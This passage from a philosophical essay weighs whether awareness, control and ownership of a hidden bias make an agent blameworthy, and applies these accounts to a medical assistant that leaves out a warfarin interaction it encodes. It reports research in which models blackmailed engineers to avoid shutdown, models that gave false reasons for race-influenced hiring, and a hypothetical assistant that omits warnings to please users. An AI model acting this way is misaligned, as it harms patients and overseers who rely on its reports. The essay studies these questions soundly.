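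Madva also discusses an incident that the psychologist Virginia Valian described. She asked a tree surgeon several questions about a damaged tree, and he addressed all his answers to the silent man beside her. The surgeon might sincerely deny any bias against women. But he could see that Valian was the one asking the questions, and Madva holds him partly to blame for not responding to her.

Levy also writes that responsibility roughly follows how accessible information is, so Madva asks why he excuses everyone whose access is less than "easy and effortless". Any such cutoff looks arbitrary to Madva. However, a grumpy person can usually recognize her mood when a friend points it out, but it is less clear that Professor P could recognize her bias. In a 2002 study by John Dovidio and his colleagues, white participants generally thought their conversations with black partners had gone well, while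 the partners tended to think the white participants were prejudiced. Madva suggests that stress or wishful thinking may have kept the white participants from noticing their own discomfort.

Newer experiments with artificially created attitudes make it less likely that people discover their biases by introspection. In *Am I A Racist?*, Levy notes that people may infer them instead. This weakens Madva's comparison with felt moods more than it weakens his conclusion, because Professor P still has a reason to be careful if she can work out from her behavior that she is biased.

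Madva's argument is hard to apply to models because a mood is something a person feels, and nobody has shown that a language model feels anything. Levy's definition avoids this problem. Madva does allow that being in a position to notice something may be enough. One of Ferrara's models could be a weak example, since its yes-or-no answers did not reveal that Ferrara had altered its hidden states, but its stated confidence fell. But Madva also thinks it plausible that only beings that can reflect on their own impulses can be responsible for anything. On this view, a model that lacks this capacity would bear no blame at all.

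### The hiring committee

Washington and Kelly argue that a person can be to blame for a biased act even if she does not know she has the bias. They start with ordinary excuses. Suppose Cate eats the cookies her roommate made for a bake sale. If she knew what they were for and was simply hungry, she is to blame. Sleepwalking would normally excuse her, but not if she was sleepwalking because she had taken Ambien, a sleeping pill she knew made her walk and binge in her sleep.

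They express this pattern as a rule that ignorance excuses a person who did not know what she was doing, or did not know why, unless she is responsible for not knowing.

Their main example is a hiring committee with three members, whom Washington and Kelly bring together from different times.

The first member is an explicit racist who knows that she holds racist views, endorses them and acts on them when she can. She also has implicit biases that she does not know about but would be proud of if she did.

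The second member is an egalitarian from 1980. She sincerely opposes racism but has implicit racial biases. Like almost everyone else, she has never heard of implicit bias. If she found out about her biases, she would be shocked and reject them.

The third member is an egalitarian from 2014. He is as sincere as she is, has similar biases and would also reject them. He has vaguely heard of implicit bias but has never looked into it or checked whether he has any, and he takes no precautions.

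The committee spends a long time discussing the applications. Many well-qualified people of different races have applied, but everyone the committee chooses to interview is white.

The racist has no excuse, since she did what she meant to do. The egalitarian from 1980 bears little blame, because she could not have been expected to know about implicit bias. The egalitarian from 2014 did not know about his own biases either, but Washington and Kelly think he falls under the exception clause, because he could and should have learned about them and covered the names on the applications. He is therefore much more to blame than the egalitarian from 1980, though less than the racist.

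Two cases support this verdict. A student misses an exam because he never checked the syllabus. A doctor does not keep up with research and loses a patient whom a new procedure would have saved. Both are ignorant, but neither has a good excuse. The student had a duty to know the exam date because he joined the class, and the doctor had a duty to know the procedure because she practices medicine. Other people have neither duty. Similarly, Washington and Kelly think that the duty to know about implicit bias falls first on people whose decisions have large effects on others, such as recruiters, teachers and social workers. Professor P is one of these people. Someone who has no such role and has never heard of implicit bias still has an excuse.

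Washington and Kelly compare implicit bias to high cholesterol, which a person can't detect by introspection but can now ask a doctor to measure. People in Shakespeare's time couldn't have their cholesterol measured, so they had no duty to. The comparison may make it seem less odd that a person should have to look outside herself to learn about her own mind.

Madva rejects the claim that nobody knew about implicit bias in 1980. The film *Gentleman's Agreement*, which won Best Picture for 1947, follows a reporter who pretends to be Jewish to study antisemitism. His love interest, who suggested the investigation, has to face her own antisemitic reactions. Madva thinks people in 1980 were less blameworthy than people are now, but not blameless. Washington and Kelly reply that an observant person in 1980 might have suspected hidden prejudice, but could not have known how it worked or which remedies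 were effective. Their reply is convincing for remedies that came out of later research. It is weaker for covering the names on applications, since a suspicion of prejudice is reason enough to do that.

### Can two people with the same mind differ in blame?

The two egalitarians are an imperfect test because only the one from 2014 has heard of implicit bias. A stricter test would add a fourth person, who sits on a committee in 2014 but knows as little about it as the egalitarian from 1980. She and the 1980 egalitarian must be equally to blame if blame depends only on a person's beliefs and motives, but they may not be if it also depends on what a person could have found out.

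A variation on the doctor's case favors the second answer. Two doctors are equally lazy about reading research, but one of them worked before the new procedure existed. Their laziness reflects equally badly on both, but only the later doctor is to blame for a death that she should have prevented. A failing can therefore be equally attributable to two people when only one of them is blameworthy.

This case depends on both doctors being lazy. If the fourth committee member had read widely and, by bad luck, missed every mention of implicit bias, blaming him would seem unfair. Washington and Kelly can agree, since they think ignorance is blameworthy only if it comes from an earlier failure, such as taking an irresponsible risk. He would then be blameworthy only if the knowledge was available and he failed to look for it when he should have.

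Language models allow an exact version of the test. Suppose a developer runs two identical copies of the medical assistant and gives only one access to a list of dangerous drug combinations. Both copies omit the warning without consulting anything. Only the copy with the list could have checked, so if models can deserve blame, the two might deserve different amounts, even though the developer created the only difference between them.

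### A model trained on papers about unreported knowledge

Like the egalitarian from 2014, a model trained on research about unreported knowledge has general information that applies to it but has not used that information to check itself. The model may even be better informed, since it might be able to explain in detail how probes work, while the egalitarian knows almost nothing about implicit bias.

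The two cases are less alike under the exception clause. The egalitarian had years in which to read about implicit bias or take a test, while the assistant may have only one conversation and usually cannot inspect its own hidden states. The egalitarian could also have declined to join the committee, whereas the developer gave the assistant its role. The cases would be more alike if the assistant had been given a list and told to check every drug pair against it, but had not done so.

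Within a single conversation, a model could have something like inferential awareness. It could reason that models sometimes omit information they encode, that it is a model, and that it may therefore be omitting something now. Information in its training data does not give the model this awareness unless the model draws that conclusion.

The assistant could also gain a limited kind of observational awareness by rereading its earlier answer. A missing drug warning can be visible in a single answer, unlike bias in marking. But the assistant would be checking its answer with the same system that made the mistake, so it might miss the mistake again. It could not learn how often it makes such mistakes unless someone gave it records of other conversations.

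### A general warning and a particular omission

A model may know that models like it can omit things they encode without knowing that a particular answer has left out the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* makes a similar distinction for people, who may know their implicit associations but not how or when these affect their behavior. The positions differ on how much a general warning matters. The table extends them to an omission by any agent that can deserve blame.

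| Position | Awareness needed for blame | What a general warning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saul | Her argument covers having a hidden state, not the omission | The agent may be to blame if it does nothing about the warning |
| Levy | The danger must be easily available to the agent as it answers | Not enough for direct blame, but it may create a duty to take precautions |
| Holroyd | Awareness of what influenced the answer is not required | It gives the agent a reason to take precautions |
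| Sher | None, if the agent had evidence and its own traits led it to miss the danger | It adds to the evidence the agent should have noticed |
| Madva | Partial awareness is enough for partial blame | It may increase blame, though background knowledge matters less than awareness at the time |
| Washington and Kelly | None, if the agent's role required it to know and it is responsible for not knowing | It makes ignorance harder to excuse |

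Levy is closer to the others than he first appears. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* he limits his claim to direct responsibility, and says that people who discover their implicit attitudes may acquire a duty to address them. He could therefore excuse Professor P's unfair mark but blame her for never covering the names. His argument would likewise excuse an omission by the assistant, but not a developer who had ignored a general warning.

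### What the developer should have known

"Should have known" fits the developer better than the assistant. The developer chose to offer medical advice, can read the research, and has time to test the assistant before patients use it. How much the developer is to blame depends on how it used these chances to find problems.

If the developer's staff see the reading of 0.97 while the man is waiting for an answer and let the answer go out without a warning, they know about the particular danger, so even Levy's condition does not excuse them. If the system stores the readings but nobody looks at them, the developer is like the student who never checked the syllabus. If the developer never built a probe, it is like the doctor who did not keep up with research, but only if probes or some other reliable check had become a reasonable precaution by then.

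A developer that looks for omissions could seem worse off than one that doesn't, because it can be blamed for not using what it learns. Washington and Kelly consider the same worry about people who make an effort to learn about implicit bias. They answer in part that a role can create a duty to find out, so a company that sells medical advice could not escape blame by avoiding tests. They do not say how much research must accumulate before a role carries this duty. Psychologists had been studying implicit bias for about two decades by 2014, whereas much of the research on unreported knowledge in language models is only a year or two old.

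## Arguments over whether lacking direct control excuses

Once Professor P learns about her bias, she can no longer plead ignorance, but she still can't switch it off before she marks the next essay. Some philosophers think this inability excuses her, while others point out that people are responsible for many things they cannot change at will.

### Saul's argument and Holroyd's reply

Jennifer Saul writes that people who learn they are probably biased "do not instantly become able to control their biases", and concludes that they do not deserve blame for them. Holroyd reconstructs the argument like this:

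1. Nobody is responsible for a mental state that she cannot control directly and immediately.
2. People cannot control their implicit biases directly and immediately.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for her implicit biases.

On a parallel argument, people are not responsible for a bias's influence on their decisions because they cannot directly control it. Holroyd puts little weight on disputing that they lack this control, since people can suppress a bias only briefly and at the risk of a rebound. She instead rejects the premise that lacking direct control excuses people, because it would excuse too much.

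Holroyd's main example is belief. Nobody can simply decide to believe that the ozone layer is intact, but a person can choose what to read about it, and if she reads only what suits her, we can blame her for the resulting belief. Holroyd also cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who doubts that belief in a Jewish conspiracy is usually an honest mistake. Arpaly thinks someone who holds on to it for years has probably been ignoring evidence out of ill will or indifference.

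These examples work best for people who know there is something to look into. Holroyd compares two women to show that people can also be responsible for biases they have not noticed. The first has openly prejudiced beliefs about black people and tries to hide them by speaking politely. The second objects to prejudice mainly because it causes tension, and is confident that she treats everyone fairly, though she has implicit biases. Both women blink more and make less eye contact around black people, and neither can stop this at will. Holroyd thinks both are responsible, because their reactions depend on beliefs and attitudes that they could change over time. Anyone who excuses the second woman for lacking direct control would have to excuse the first too.

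The comparison is a good reason to doubt that lacking direct control is enough to excuse someone. It is less clear that the two women are equally responsible for their reactions. The prejudiced woman may deserve blame for her beliefs regardless of how often she blinks. The complacent woman could hardly have guessed that her reasons for valuing fairness would affect her eye contact, and the main study linking such reasons to implicit bias found only a correlation.

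### Ecological control

Holroyd and Kelly (2016), in *Implicit Bias, Character and Control*, develop this reply using the philosopher Andy Clark's idea of "ecological control". A person has ecological control when automatic processes, and sometimes objects around her, serve her goals without her managing every detail. When she reaches for a coffee mug, for example, she does not consciously shape her fingers to fit the handle. She can also arrange her office to reduce distractions.

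Holroyd and Kelly distinguish taking ecological control from exercising it. A tennis player takes control when she practices a stroke, and exercises it when she later hits the ball without thinking. People can take control of a bias by changing their surroundings, for instance by removing names from job applications or hanging pictures of admired black people. They can also train a mental habit, such as thinking "safe" whenever they see a black face.

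People can exercise ecological control without ever deliberately setting out to. In Moskowitz and Li's experiments, an active commitment to fairness seemed to curb people's biases automatically. Holroyd and Kelly count this as control because the person's own values bring her behavior into line with what she cares about, even if she never notices. They think anyone who denies this must also deny that people control much of their everyday behavior, which depends on similar processes.

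One might object that the tennis player practiced to hit the ball well, whereas the fair-minded person never tried to weaken her bias. Her fairness could be a lucky side effect of her values. Holroyd and Kelly concede that a person must sometimes be able to control her behavior by reflecting on it, though she need not do so every time. They disagree with each other about whether she must know about her bias, so they leave that question open.

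Another objection, from the philosopher Jonathan Webber, is that people may be biased about race, age, gender, height, class and much else, and nobody can arrange her surroundings to counter all of these. Holroyd and Kelly reply that a person can still deserve credit for trying, and that good habits and commitments can protect her without a separate precaution for each bias. However, the effects of the short exercises that psychologists have tested faded within days. In response, *Probing the Unorthodox* recommends combining indirect techniques with a moderate form of direct control.

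### Levy on sensitivity to reasons

Neil Levy agrees that responsibility does not require conscious control. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he gives the example of improvising musicians, who can be surprised by what they play but are still responsible for it. He follows the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in understanding control as systematic sensitivity to reasons. A witty person controls her jokes because they fit the mood and topic, and she would have said something else if these had been different.

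Levy argues that biased acts fail this test. Suppose a man's implicit attitudes lead him to hire a male candidate over a better qualified woman. His choice is sexist because he did not give her qualifications their proper weight. To control whether the choice was sexist, he needed to be sensitive to those qualifications, but his implicit attitudes made him insensitive to them. Levy concludes that the man lacked the control that responsibility requires.

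This argument depends on implicit attitudes being generally unresponsive to reasons, and Levy thinks they respond to some reasons but not others. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he notes that people will pay more for clothes worn by a celebrity they like, but less if the clothes have since been washed. This looks like a kind of reasoning rather than mere association, because people usually have positive associations with clean laundry. But in experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, the label "not poison" made people uneasy, as if they had registered "poison" and missed the "not". An attitude that isn't sensitive to negation won't respond to a great deal of evidence.

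Holroyd answers that biases can respond to reasons, even if those reasons are bad. For instance, people may rely more on a stereotype when it protects their self-esteem. People can also indirectly make their decisions more responsive to good reasons. *A Patchier Picture Still* disputes the contrast between implicit attitudes and beliefs, arguing that many implicit attitudes respond to evidence and that some ordinary beliefs respond less. If so, Levy's test might also excuse people who act on stubborn beliefs.

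Holroyd and colleagues add that an attitude can fit a person's values without responding to her reasoning. An open racist's automatic reactions, for example, may serve his racist goals. This does not help with Professor P, whose bias conflicts with her values. Indirect control is a better answer in her case, but it shows only that she could have made her marking more sensitive to good reasons by covering the names beforehand, not that it was sensitive to them when she read the essay.

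Levy can accept this, since he denies only that people are directly responsible for such acts. According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, he was asked about drunk drivers after one of his lectures and said that they are only indirectly responsible for the harm they cause, but that this is not a lesser kind of responsibility. The post objects that direct responsibility may then not be the kind that matters most. Levy could blame Professor P as severely as Holroyd does, as long as he blames her for not covering the names.

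Levy also needs to distinguish the implicitly biased man in his hiring example from an openly sexist employer, who ignores women's qualifications too and whom nobody would excuse. Levy could reply that the sexist employer can recognize that the qualifications count against his choice, while the biased man does not notice that he is discounting them. But then the difference between them seems to lie partly in awareness rather than control.

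### Buckwalter's case against the argument from inability

Buckwalter (2018), in *Implicit attitudes and the ability argument*, criticizes a version of the control argument that is about actions:

1. A person cannot control one of her implicit attitudes.
2. That attitude causes her to do something.
3. She is morally responsible for doing it only if she can control doing it.
4. Therefore she is not morally responsible for doing it.

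Buckwalter thinks the evidence establishes none of the premises, and that the conclusion would not follow even if they were all true. The first premise is that she cannot control the attitude, while the third is about controlling the action. Connecting them requires assuming that people who cannot control a mental state also cannot control what it causes them to do.

This assumption is false of many mental states. Someone insulted by a colleague may be unable to stop herself from getting angry, but she can usually still stop herself from saying something cruel, and we blame her if she doesn't. She can feel her anger, though, whereas Professor P may feel nothing that warns her when she is about to give an unfair mark. The example shows a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that Professor P could have controlled the mark.

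Buckwalter's evidence against the first premise includes a study in which people showed less bias on part of an IAT after researchers told them to be careful not to stereotype. He acknowledges that such changes are small and may not last. Against the second premise, he argues that implicit attitudes probably explain only a little of what people do, so people keep most of their control. If so, implicit bias also explains less of the harm for which anyone might be responsible.

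The third premise resembles the principle that "ought implies can," meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Buckwalter and Turri tested whether people accept this principle. In one of their stories, Michael, whose legs have been paralyzed since birth, sees a girl drowning in a park and is the only person nearby. Most participants said that Michael had an obligation to save her even though he was unable to. They also strongly denied that he deserved blame for failing.

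Buckwalter concludes that people can have a responsibility they are unable to fulfill, although blame may depend more on ability. The participants may have meant only that someone ought to save the girl, and their answers do not show what obligations people really have. Even if Buckwalter is right, this part of his case does not refute Saul, who argues that people do not deserve blame.

### Asking for improvement without blame

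The philosopher Daphne Brandenburg also separates holding someone responsible from blaming him. She wanted to explain a practice in psychiatric care, where clinicians who think a patient could not control himself when he threw a chair across the room may still hold him responsible for it without blaming him. She calls this attitude the "nurturing stance".

Her explanation depends on two meanings of "can". A person who has never studied Chinese cannot speak it today, but she can learn. Similarly, the patient could not control himself when he threw the chair, but he can develop more self-control. The clinicians ask him to work on this, and Brandenburg thinks he may become open to blame if he ignores them.

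The same reasoning applies to implicit bias. Suppose a colleague finds a pattern in three years of Professor P's marks, shows it to her and asks her to start marking more fairly. He need not assume that she could have prevented the bias from affecting any of those marks. His request also gives her information about herself that she could not get by introspection. The request makes sense only if she can understand it and change her behavior in response.

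The nurturing stance is less convincing as a judgment about the past. Taking it means judging that a person made too little effort to develop an ability, but Professor P may have had no reason to make an effort before her colleague spoke.

### What the assistant and its developer can do

These philosophers write about people, so applying their views to the medical assistant is an inference. It helps to begin with what could have prevented the assistant from omitting the warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, and who could have done it:

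| Step | Who can take it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is unsure and suggest asking a pharmacist | The assistant | Some sign that the answer may be incomplete |
| Check a draft for missing warnings | The assistant | Room to write and revise before answering |
| Look up the two drugs in a database | The assistant | Access, which the developer has to provide |
| Answer in a format with a line for drug interactions | The assistant, or the patient by asking for it | Nothing further |
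| Set off an alarm when a probe reading is high | The developer | Access to the hidden states |
| Change the hidden states, or the habit of leaving out warnings | The developer | Further training |

The assistant could take the first four steps within a conversation, and some evidence suggests such steps help. Worked examples in the prompt made the small model in the logic study much more accurate, and step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.1 much less biased on the word test. But the researchers wrote the examples and chose whether the model would reason, and a model that can check its answer when told to may never do so otherwise.

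The assistant has little control over the last step. Lindsey's aquarium experiment suggests that models have slight direct control over their hidden states, but correcting a habit of leaving out warnings would take far more.

Levy's idea of control is easier to test in a model than in a person. The developer could ask the assistant the same question thousands of times, changing only the second drug, and count how often it gives a warning when the combination is dangerous and when it is safe. If the two rates hardly differed, the assistant would fail Levy's test for control over the omission. If it warned about some dangerous pairs but not others, Levy would have to say how much sensitivity is enough for control.

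Levy thinks Professor P's implicit attitude responds poorly to reasons. The assistant's hidden state responds well to them, since the probe reading is high for the dangerous pair, but the assistant's answer does not reflect this information. The information would have to affect the answer before it could give the assistant any control.

### Managing oneself and being managed

Holroyd's reply to Saul relies on what people can do over time. Professor P can decide in September to cover the names, remember to do it in December, and find out in June whether her marks have changed. A model usually cannot manage itself in this way. Its developer chooses and carries out its training, and an assistant without memory between conversations cannot carry a decision from one to the next.

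It matters who does the managing. Suppose a dean removes the names from essays before Professor P sees them. Her marks become fairer, but she deserves no credit because the dean controlled this. A developer that retrains the assistant to mention drug interactions is in the dean's position.

The contrast is not absolute, because parents and teachers shape a child's character long before she can shape it herself, and we still hold her responsible as an adult. But at some point she becomes able to examine what they taught her and change it. An assistant would come closer to having that ability if it could save a note to check every pair of drugs and read it in later conversations. A person with severe memory loss can manage her life with a notebook in much the same way.

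If models can be responsible at all, this difference affects some accounts of control more than others. It leaves Saul's argument largely unchanged. Like Professor P, the assistant cannot directly change the state that researchers detect in it, so Saul's argument would excuse it for having that state, but not for failing to look up the drugs while answering if it could have. Levy's test still applies, because it concerns how answers vary with reasons and does not require memory.

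Holroyd's appeal to long-term control mostly fails for an assistant without memory. The developer has that control, so her reasoning supports holding the developer responsible instead. The assistant can deliberately take ecological control only on a small scale, for example by writing itself a checklist at the start of a conversation.

The nurturing stance has the same difficulty. If the patient complains about the missing warning, the assistant can apologize and be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but without memory or further training it cannot develop a lasting ability in response. He would achieve more by complaining to the developer.

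Buckwalter's criticism applies to models as well as people, since a model's answer may be controllable even when its hidden state is not. For example, a database lookup could correct the answer without changing the hidden state. But his claim that someone can still have a duty after losing the ability to fulfill it applies to models only if they can have duties.

The unintentional form of ecological control fits an AI model best, because it requires no plan or memory. If training gave the assistant something like a commitment to protecting patients, that commitment could prevent omissions in every conversation without the assistant noticing. Holroyd and Kelly would still require that the assistant can sometimes control its behavior by reflection. An assistant that checks its draft against a standard and revises it does something similar, but Vallor and Vierkant deny that current machines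 have the understanding and deliberation that moral agency requires.

### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

A trained commitment could work this way only if it affected behavior in situations that were not in the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In earlier research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The new study compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude.

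Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on examples of good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. The article also reports that three million tokens of examples in which an AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas improved the model's behavior as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

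The advice was about other people's problems, but it changed how the model acted when it faced its own. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, which suggests that good behavior on a test may not carry over to other situations. These findings loosely parallel Devine's finding about people who value fairness for its own sake, because in both cases behavior was better where the reasons went beyond meeting an outside standard.

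These results do not show whether trained values curb an influence that the model does not report. Blackmail is visible in what a model writes, but a missing warning or a small hiring bias is easy to overlook. Training can also have unintended effects, which may be why some newer models in the hiring studies favored Black candidates. If training for fairness produced that bias, the models' values influenced their decisions without making those decisions fair, which would not count as ecological control.

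A developer could test the medical assistant more directly by training a copy on conversations about why patients need to know about risks, none of which mention drug combinations. The developer could then compare how often the copy and the original omit warnings about dangerous combinations. If the copy omitted far fewer warnings, even when it wrote no reasoning before its answer, that would be evidence of something like the unintentional control that Holroyd and Kelly describe, although the developer would still have chosen the value and trained it into the copy.

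## Arguments over whether the hidden state is the agent's own

Suppose Professor P neither knew about her bias nor could have controlled it. A student who learned of it might still think less of her as a person. Philosophers who defend attributionism would agree with the student, because they hold that people are responsible for whatever expresses who they are, whether or not they chose it or knew about it. Their main opponents are volitionists. *Two faces of responsibility for beliefs* describes volitionists as requiring awareness and at least indirect control.

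### Attitudes as judgments

In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, Angela Smith (2006) defends the rational relations view. A person is responsible for something if it reflects her judgment about what reasons she has, so that others could in principle ask her to justify it. She can be asked to justify distrusting her neighbor, even if she never chose to, but she can only be asked to explain why she is short. The judgments need not be conscious, and Smith thinks they also show in what a person notices and neglects.

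Pamela Hieronymi defends a related view in *Controlling Attitudes* (2006). On her view, to believe something is to have settled whether it is true, and to intend something is to have settled whether to do it. Because the attitude is a person's own answer to a question, others can ask that person for reasons. The person can change the attitude by reconsidering the question, but not simply by deciding to change it.

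Smith (2012), *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, extends the view to someone who sincerely believes in equality but finds herself treating a person's race as a reason not to hire him. Smith thinks we can still ask her to justify this, because what she says she believes does not settle what she treats as a reason. On this view, Professor P is responsible for her marking, though how much blame she deserves is a separate question. According to a notice for a talk by Smith at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, she holds that people are generally less blameworthy for implicit biases than for explicit ones.

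Hieronymi's version is harder to apply to Professor P, who has already considered whether black students are equally able and concluded that they are. If P's association persists anyway, it is hard to see what question it answers. Smith could compare P to someone who fears spiders but believes they are harmless. Smith holds such a person responsible for both attitudes, although they conflict. But she does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias, so her verdict on P depends on whether an implicit bias is more like an unreasonable fear or a phobia.

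Susan Wolf objects that views of this kind make responsibility too shallow, because defective tires and broken machines also have bad qualities that show in what they do, and nobody thinks they deserve blame. Smith replies that moral criticism includes a demand for justification. By contrast, when she failed a hearing test at school, she learned something about her hearing but was not asked to justify it.

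This reply distinguishes Professor P from a tire, but the medical assistant is a harder case. If the man with the sore knee asked why it had left out the warning, it would probably give a reason. But on Smith's view, asking for a reason makes sense only if the omission reflected a judgment about reasons, and a fluent answer is weak evidence that it did. The models in the hiring studies gave plausible reasons for decisions that actually depended on race or gender.

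### Ill will and indifference

Nomy Arpaly thinks a person's moral concern shows in what they respond to, which may differ from what they believe they ought to do. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Similarly, she thinks people deserve blame for wrongs that come from ill will or indifference to what matters morally.

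Professor P has no conscious ill will toward her black students, and her anti-racist work suggests that she is not indifferent to them. But if a student showed her that his essay was as good as a classmate's and she refused to reread it, that would be evidence of indifference. Her reaction to a complaint may therefore be better evidence of her attitude than the original mark.

Nothing in the medical example suggests that the assistant wishes the man harm. A lack of concern is a moral failing only in something capable of concern, which is why nobody blames a thermometer for not caring about patients. Indifference may seem a more plausible explanation than malice for the assistant's failure to act on the danger, but it would not establish a moral failing, because nobody has shown that the assistant is capable of concern.

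### Cares that a person does not recognize

Michael Brownstein argued in 2015 that implicitly biased acts can express what a person cares about. In his broad sense of "care", a person cares about something if it reliably affects her feelings, attention and actions. As Holroyd and colleagues explain, he looks for cares in patterns of behavior across different situations, and allows that a person's cares may conflict and that she may be wrong about what they are.

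A single act can mislead us about what a person cares about. In Brownstein's example, Jack volunteers at a soup kitchen because he wants to help people. He meets Jill there, and the next week he goes back to impress her. To find out which care explains the second visit, we could ask whether he still goes when Jill is away, or whether he would watch horror movies if she liked them.

Brownstein applies this idea to a computer task in which players must shoot armed men but not unarmed ones. Most white players are more likely to shoot an unarmed black man than an unarmed white man. Planning to think "safe" on seeing a black face reduced this bias, while planning to think "accurate" did not. Brownstein takes this as evidence that the mistakes involve fear and not just carelessness. He concludes that the supposed danger of black men matters to these players, even if they reject the stereotype.

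Brownstein's evidence for a lasting pattern is weaker. A person's care should show up in many parts of her life, but the studies he cites mostly measured different people on different tasks. Scores on implicit tests also predict behavior only weakly and change with the setting. Brownstein himself calls for studies that follow people over time. Professor P would fit his account fairly well, since she gives black students lower marks and is less patient with them in person.

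Brownstein thinks such acts reflect on people morally, but he leaves open whether people deserve blame for them and doubts that people can be asked to justify them. Smith disagrees because she thinks something reflects on a person morally only if others can ask that person to justify it. She and David Shoemaker dispute this using the example of a mother who still loves her son after he becomes a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks the mother's love reflects who she is without resting on reasons. Smith replies that the mother probably would not love her son if she had given him up at birth, so her love rests on reasons that come from their shared history. Smith admits she sees no way to settle the disagreement.

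### Levy's test of integration

Neil Levy (2005) objects to attributionism in general. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, he distinguishes being a bad person from being blameworthy, and Smith's view leaves little room for this distinction. Smith counts that in her view's favor, because she does not want to treat people as passive victims of their own characters.

Levy also argues that implicit biases fail the attributionists' own test. He thinks an attitude is part of a person's stance only if it is integrated with the rest of her mind, so that it responds to her other beliefs and values. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond to some reasons but not to others. Professor P's association persists even though it conflicts with her considered views, so Levy would say it does not express her stance.

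Brownstein replies that a self can contain conflicts, borrowing the philosopher Chandra Sripada's picture of the self as a mosaic. A person can rationally care about two things that get in each other's way, such as a career and a family, but cannot rationally believe two things she knows are incompatible. Professor P's commitment to equality and her bias could both be part of who she is.

Both positions face an objection. If conflict with a person's other values is enough to disown an attitude, a man who is kind to everyone except his wife might be able to disown his cruelty to her. Levy could answer that the cruelty is well integrated if the man plans it, hides it and makes excuses for it. The mosaic picture, by contrast, could make every stray impulse part of the self. Brownstein tries to avoid this by requiring a pattern across many situations.

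Developers could test integration in a model more directly than psychologists can in a person. They could alter the information about warfarin in the assistant's hidden states and see whether its other responses changed, such as its answer to a direct question about the two drugs or its advice to a dentist planning an extraction. If all of these changed, the information would be well integrated, even if it had no effect on the answer about the sore knee.

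### Glasgow's middle position

Joshua Glasgow, in a chapter of *Implicit Bias and Philosophy* (2016), argues that disowning an attitude excuses people in some cases but not in others. As Holroyd and colleagues summarize his argument, it starts with Harry Frankfurt's example of a drug user who wishes he did not want the drug. Rejecting the desire seems to excuse him. But rejecting the desire that led him to cheat does not excuse a man who cheats on his partner, and Glasgow thinks the same is true of prejudice.

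Whether rejecting an attitude excuses a person depends on what the attitude is about. Glasgow later suggests that this matters because it indicates the kind or degree of harm involved. Infidelity and prejudice both damage relationships, and the partner or student is wronged regardless of how the wrongdoer feels about it. Professor P's sincere rejection of her bias would therefore not excuse her.

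Glasgow acknowledges that this departs from the common-sense view that the conditions for responsibility are the same for every attitude. A critic could say he confuses how bad an act is with how responsible the person is for it. Serious harm might give Professor P a stronger duty to compensate her students without making the bias any more her own.

Luc Faucher, whom Holroyd and colleagues also discuss, thinks the conditions for responsibility depend on a person's position. In his view, people who suffer discrimination judge responsibility without asking what the other person consciously intended, but intention matters from the perspective of those who discriminate. If he is right, Professor P and her student could reach different verdicts without either being mistaken.

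### A bad attitude and an unused truth

These philosophers disagree about whether Professor P's bias is her own, but they agree that it is objectionable. The assistant's information about warfarin, by contrast, is true and useful. A doctor and a poisoner might both know that ibuprofen is dangerous to take with warfarin, so the knowledge alone does not show what either of them cares about.

Some philosophers think a person can be wronged by a belief alone. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, ask whether a computer's beliefs, or states that resemble beliefs, could also wrong someone. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman with four juvenile misdemeanors, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. One of the two authors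 thinks the score wronged Borden even if nobody had seen or used it, and the other does not. Either way, it is hard to see how the assistant could wrong the man with the sore knee merely by encoding a true fact about his medicines.

If the assistant wronged him, it did so by failing to use the information. Ma and Valton suggest that an AI system might owe it to people to hold certain beliefs or to handle evidence in certain ways. The assistant might similarly owe it to its patients to use the information it encodes, though this extends their idea. Ma and Valton leave open whether the system or its developers would be responsible for a failure.

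The assistant may not believe that taking ibuprofen with warfarin is dangerous. Ma and Valton propose that a believer is typically disposed to reason and act as if the belief were true. By that standard, an assistant that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin either lacks the belief or holds it only weakly. Smith's and Hieronymi's views would then barely apply, since both concern a person's judgments.

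Levy treats the poor integration of Professor P's bias as a reason to excuse her. The assistant, by contrast, had true information that should have affected its answer and did not, so the poor integration is itself the fault. Levy's argument therefore cannot excuse the omission in the same way, though it could still do so indirectly if the omission was an isolated failure that did not fit the assistant's usual behavior.

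Glasgow's position also changes when the attitude is harmless. Professor P would reject her association if she discovered it, but the assistant would probably confirm the fact about warfarin if someone showed it the evidence. It might disown the omission instead. The content of the hidden state doesn't show how harmful the result is here, since a harmless fact was involved in a dangerous answer. If the harm is what matters to Glasgow, disowning the omission might not excuse it, because a patient relies on medical advice much as a student relies on fair marking. But this assumes that the assistant can be responsible at all.

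### Omissions that please the user

A pattern of omissions could reveal more about the assistant than a single fact does. Suppose the developer tests the assistant in 1,000 conversations about dangerous drug combinations. In half, the user hopes to take the second drug, and in the other half the user has no preference. If the assistant omitted the warning in 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, its answers would seem to depend on what users wanted to hear.

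As with Jack's visit to the soup kitchen, the developer would then have to look at other situations. If the assistant also praised weak essays and agreed with users' arithmetic mistakes, that would be evidence that it puts approval before accuracy. If it omitted warnings only when users mentioned hiking, a quirk of its training text would be a better explanation.

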